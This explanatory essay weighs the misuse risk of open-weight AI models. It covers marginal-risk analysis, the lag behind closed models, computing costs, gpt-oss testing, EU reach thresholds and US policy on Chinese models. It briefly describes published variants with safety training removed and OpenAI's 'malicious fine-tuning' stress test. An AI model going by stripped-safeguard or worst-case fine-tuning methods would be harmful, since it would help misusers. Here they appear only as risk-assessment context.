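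But the espionage group was using Anthropic's own closed model, so the case also shows that a determined group doesn't need open weights. Anthropic could cut the group off, though, which no developer could have done if the attackers had been running downloaded weights on their own machines. People also publish variants of open models with the safety training removed, so refusals built into the original release offer little protection against either kind of misuser.

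### Risk compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating a release's marginal risk, meaning the amount it adds to existing risk, and applied them to two threats as an illustration. The table condenses their February 2024 analysis.

| Step | Finding weaknesses in software | Sexual fake images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search | Individuals or online groups target public figures or people they know |
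| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for automated searching | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting bugs | Websites remove known images, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence that open models add risk | No known successful use by attackers | Models tuned to specific people, with real victims |
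| Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use AI too | Hard, because many models run on a phone or laptop |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software weaknesses and considerable for fake sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. For instance, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous germs without checking whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

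Their framework helps explain why downloads are a poor guide to risk. If a new model is weaker than a popular one of the same size, even a very determined group gains nothing from it, because the better model is already available. The little-used K2-Horizon-375B probably adds little risk because stronger open models came out around the same time. A model that is unpopular only because it is hard to run may still add a great deal of risk, because a group with enough chips gets something it couldn't download before.

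The low rating for software weaknesses has not held up well. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose, but the NCSC now links open models to a marked rise in attacks. Their rating also assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and invest in using them. According to Martin, David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature. But some of these attackers already buy resold access to closed models, and others would do the same if open models disappeared, so only part of the rise counts as marginal risk from open releases.

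Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding it. They also acknowledge that it covers only known threats, and they chose to leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over.

A more serious objection is that the baseline moves with each release. If each of ten successive releases made an attack 10% cheaper, every developer could truthfully say that its model added little, yet together the releases would cut the cost by 65%. Each developer would be pointing to substitutes that exist only because other developers released them. Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers already have an equally good one. That is a fair point about a single release, but it doesn't help anyone judge the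 trend. Assessors could track the trend by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in a particular year.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are one natural baseline, so it matters how long the best open model takes to catch up with them. For each major open release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on a general index of ability, and measured the lag as the time between the two releases.

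Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out. Other flagship models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at release. Hugging Face's autumn review put the lag at two to five months.

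Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using a different kind of test, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open one. It was doubling every 3.9 months for open models, so the gap might shrink if both trends continued.

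The lag was much longer a few years ago. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, followed nine models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, but it took 23 months for anyone to release the weights of a model that matched GPT-3, which Meta did with OPT-175B. Until then, most groups that had the weights of such a model had built it themselves through incremental research, which took money and expertise that few misusers have. Today misusers can download a much better model within months of its closed equivalent.

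A model's general lag can hide large differences between its abilities. By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind, and in July 2026 Shen reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks (*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Days later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of whether models can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

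Open models have improved at hacking since then, but they still seem to be further behind closed models in hacking than in general. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the hacking lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two closed models that OpenAI released in March and April (157 and 162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the exact lag is uncertain.

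The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a few months to look for weaknesses before attackers do, using a stronger model than attackers can download. It helps much less if defenders don't fix what they find, or if attackers can also get access to the closed models. The lag also doesn't measure how many people can run the open model once it is released.

### Which obstacles slow a determined group?

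Computing needs probably slow a determined group more than the other factors that keep uptake low, but they don't stop every group. At $2 an hour per chip, renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $21,500 a week. The newest chips cost more, but a state agency or a successful ransomware gang could afford several times that price. A small group with little money might have to use a hosting company instead. Kapoor and colleagues note that these companies know which models their customers run, so developers could work with them to detect misuse. A group that rents ordinary cloud machines and loads the weights itself is harder to notice. High computing needs may reduce the risk partly by pushing poorer groups towards companies that can monitor them.

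Poor quality protects against both kinds of misuser, since neither has much reason to choose a weak model. But low uptake isn't reassuring in itself, because some strong models also have few downloads. Other strong models are popular. GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking on Epoch AI's index, was popular from its first week, so attackers looking for the most capable model could easily find it.

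Missing tool support delays ordinary users much longer than experts. People with home computers waited six months for a single contributor to get DeepSeek V3.2's new design working in llama.cpp. A group with one good programmer could probably have done the same work in private. Anthropic's prediction about attackers' own code suggests that the most dangerous groups will be those that are best at this kind of work.

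Thin documentation should matter even less to experts. A missing example or an unclear description may put off someone choosing between fifty models, but a skilled programmer can work out much of what they need from the configuration file and by testing the model. Poor documentation could still slow a group with money and no technical staff. Ordinary users follow tutorials and stay with the model they know out of habit, but a group planning a serious attack has a strong reason to compare alternatives. Low uptake doesn't stop such a group, though choosing a popular model can help it by providing adapters, guides and working software that other people have made.

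Licences and access forms do little to stop people who intend to break the law. Kapoor and colleagues write that limits on use are hard for developers to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore. The most popular Flux model had a non-commercial licence and gated access, yet Flux soon became a common base for deepfakes. A strict licence can therefore make a release look safer by reducing its use among companies, without deterring the people assessors worry about most.

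A lack of maintenance isn't much of an obstacle either, because weights don't wear out and a group can keep an old copy of the software that runs them.

Computing costs are also the obstacle most likely to shrink. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest hosted model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months. At that rate, a capability that costs $100,000 to use today would cost less than $2,000 in four years. Much of the fall probably came from newer, smaller models matching older ones, so a huge model that few people can run now may never become popular, but a smaller model with the same abilities could reach ordinary users within a few years. Defenders have the same few years to prepare, although many recent AI-assisted attacks succeeded because organisations had left familiar weaknesses unfixed.

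## How do developers and governments use evidence of uptake?

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, trying to let early use guide later releases. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four. Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps left time to analyse risks and benefits before the next version. By August OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions already public, according to a newsletter summary, *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

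That finding was weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with copies on their own machines. Even perfect monitoring would have left considerable doubt. Suppose 10,000 people had tried the smaller versions and OpenAI could detect every misuse. If 3 in 10,000 users misused the model, the chance of seeing no misuse would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. Seeing none would make a higher rate unlikely, but a million users of the full model could still include 300 who misused it. The full model might also attract people who had found the smaller ones too weak.

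By August, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, which it had not yet released. That month, two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling also produced a version. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give future developers a test case of a complete staged release.

### What OpenAI tested before gpt-oss

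OpenAI released its next open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. This time it tried to find out in advance how much harm a skilled misuser could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe "malicious fine-tuning", training the model to be as dangerous as possible before anyone else can. For biology, they rewarded it for completing tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

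Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release decision: whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High capability level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

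Neither answer depends on how many people would use the models. That makes sense for harms that one capable group could cause, but less so for everyday misuse, where the number of users matters. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision, so OpenAI may have considered other things as well.

The second question also treats models with similar scores as substitutes, even when one is much easier to run. A model as large as DeepSeek-R1 needs several data-centre chips even at four bits per weight, while gpt-oss-120b needs only one. If the only comparable open model had been that large, gpt-oss would have made the same ability available to many more people without scoring any higher. Both gpt-oss models became the most downloaded in their size bands.

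### Reach in European law

The EU's AI Act formally takes uptake into account. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model gets this label if it has very strong capabilities, which regulators presume if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also apply the label if it decides, using criteria in Annex XIII, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

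Under that annex to the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider a model's number of registered end-users and whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Commission presumes a high impact once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching that number doesn't determine the classification by itself, because the Commission also considers criteria such as benchmark results and autonomy.

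The 10,000 figure is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. An ungated release on the Hub is available to every business with an account there. If all those businesses count, the release could pass the threshold on its first day, and the threshold would also cover thousands of models that nobody uses. But those businesses registered with Hugging Face, not with the developer. If only the developer's own registered customers count, the same release may have none, and the threshold would miss the most popular models.

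The Commission's 2025 guidelines give a rough test for who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version on 100 million tokens would take less than 0.001% of the original computing. Hardly anyone who uploads a derivative would therefore take on a model provider's duties, and the developer of the base model usually doesn't know who uses the derivatives.

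### Counting the users of a downloadable model

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with it by giving it inputs and getting responses. They don't count people who only read an article that the model wrote, because that would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

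Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about bias. A model that tends to argue against regulating AI, or repeats gender stereotypes in stories, barely matters with a thousand users, but with millions it might gradually shift public opinion, even if it isn't especially capable. They think such harms are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly happening already. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for developers gave these harms little weight, and all four of its main systemic risks came from capabilities.

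They reject Hub downloads and likes, GitHub stars, search traffic and news coverage as measures of reach, because none of these shows how many people use a model each month or how many of those users are in the EU. Surveys wouldn't work either, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

Instead, they want whoever makes a model available to users to report its usage. Each month, a company that runs a chat website or sells access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) would tell regulators how many people sent each model more than a minimum number of requests. Regulators would then add up the reports for each model. Only organisations with thousands of users would have to report, and Röttger and colleagues expect there to be a few hundred of them. They suggest that reach should count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions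 of users. This is a much higher threshold than 10,000 businesses, although one business user may serve many people.

Reports of user numbers from organizations that run open-weight models would measure uptake far better than download counts. A bank that runs a model for its staff would report every user, while the Hub may have recorded only one download. Some people would be counted twice, for example if they use the same model through two websites, but Röttger and colleagues think this would make little difference. They don't address whether regulators have the legal power to demand the reports.

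The proposal leaves out individuals who run a model privately, a gap that matters more for open models than for closed ones. Röttger and colleagues expect these users to be too few to affect a threshold in the millions. That may be wrong for Qwen. Its compressed copies get roughly 40 million downloads a month, probably largely from such people, though the downloads are spread over many models and include repeats.

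The other gap is that each model's users are counted separately. A widely used base model could have hundreds of fine-tuned versions that each stay under the threshold, even if most of them inherited the same bias. Regulators could add the users of derivatives to the base model's total, but they would need reliable records of which model each derivative came from, and some derivatives will have lost the bias in further training.

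### From monitoring to a debate about bans

The United States has no comparable legal test. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on telecoms policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict those then available (NTIA, 2024). It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence and act if necessary, which could include limiting access to future models. But NTIA warned that the government didn't have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

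President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025. Government testers have since examined prominent Chinese releases, including Kimi K3, but those tests measure what a model can do. Officials seem to rely on the same public figures as everyone else to judge how widely people use it. Telecomlive's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, a news report on a paper for Congress, cites rankings from Hugging Face and OpenRouter.

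Those figures have become part of an argument about whether to restrict Chinese models. Since 2025, officials had considered several options, including putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for those models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Kimi K3's success revived these efforts in July 2026, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials also discussed forbidding American cloud companies to do business with the developers. The Decoder reported that the administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to promoting American models.

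The US government's voluntary scheme for checking powerful models before release doesn't fill the gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme's text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

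The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies post on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a way to discourage their use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

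A wide ban on hosting Chinese models would probably affect ordinary customers most, because many of them use these models through hosting companies and would have to switch. People who already had the weights could keep using them.

### Dependence as the danger

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models with network equipment from Huawei, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and equipment from another Chinese company. They think AI models could be harder to remove, because people can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

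The committees spent seven months requesting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and learned far more than download counts would have shown. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to Chinese developers, so sales figures wouldn't have revealed this use.

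DoorDash's answers show the difference between trying a model and depending on it. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

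DoorDash had some reason to play down its dependence when writing to investigators. Still, if its account is roughly right, a count of deployed models would greatly overstate the disruption from a withdrawal. The comparison with Huawei would also be weaker, since most of DoorDash's uses would need no costly replacement programme. The chairmen have a stronger case about the future. They point to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The risk would be losing access to future versions, as Choi described for Korean developers.

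Three companies are too few to show how common the use of Chinese models is, and the committees presumably wrote to firms they already suspected of it. The report also puts China's share of downloads on the leading site for open models at 41% over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That matches the figure in Hugging Face's spring review, which covered the year to February, so the report's figure was probably nine months old. A Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, gave more recent data, reporting that the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

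*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report whose twelve recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures would reduce dependence on Chinese models but do little about misuse, which the chairmen also warn about. They cite an attacker who broke into South Korean banks this autumn with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, but removing Chinese models from American companies wouldn't have stopped that attacker.

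### Forecasting, monitoring and tracing

Uptake data can help with a release in three ways, and no single organisation holds everything needed for any of them.

| Use | What people need to know | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting before release | Early uptake of similar models, hardware needs, planned tool support | Hugging Face has the download histories, the developer knows its plans |
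| Monitoring after release | Monthly users of the model and its derivatives, signs of misuse | Hosting companies and firms running the model, security agencies, victims |
| Tracing dependence when a flaw appears | Which models and products contain the weights | The Hub for labelled derivatives, each company for its own systems |

Forecasts of uptake are likely to be poor. A developer could start with the download curves of models of the same size, but these differ enormously, even between models from one developer, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5. Someone assessing a release could instead consider two or three uptake scenarios and check whether the decision changes between them. If a model would be too dangerous at 10 million users but acceptable at 10,000, expecting low uptake is a weak reason to publish it, because the forecast could easily be wrong.

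Monitoring can't undo a release, but developers can use it to make decisions about the next one, hosting companies can use it as a warning, and defenders can use it to learn what to prepare for. Hosting companies can report how many customers a model has, but those counts leave out misusers who run the weights themselves. Security agencies and companies discovered the rise in AI-assisted hacking by investigating attacks, so incident reports are probably a better early warning of misuse than user counts.

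The third use matters when someone finds a flaw that derivatives may have inherited. Bot Mutiny reports that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Anyone using such a model to write software would want to know this, including customers of products that don't name their base model.

An investigator could begin by tracing derived models through the Hub's lineage labels, but missing labels would hide some of them. If publishers labelled two links in every three, a search would reach a model three steps from the base only about 30% of the time, because (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. Comparing file hashes would find exact copies of the weights but not fine-tuned or compressed versions, because any change to a file changes its hash. Searching public code for the model's name would find some programs that load it, but none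 whose code is private.

For private systems, companies need their own records. The House chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Such a list might have helped Cursor's customers, who didn't learn that the company had built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model until an independent developer worked it out. These lists would be useful for models from any country, since American and European models can have flaws too.

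Records of which models companies use could become less accurate if they are also used to shame those companies. A firm that expects bad publicity for naming a Chinese model has a reason to describe its systems vaguely or avoid asking its suppliers what they use. If the aim is to warn people about a flaw in a model, companies would probably answer more honestly in a confidential register than in a notice on their websites.
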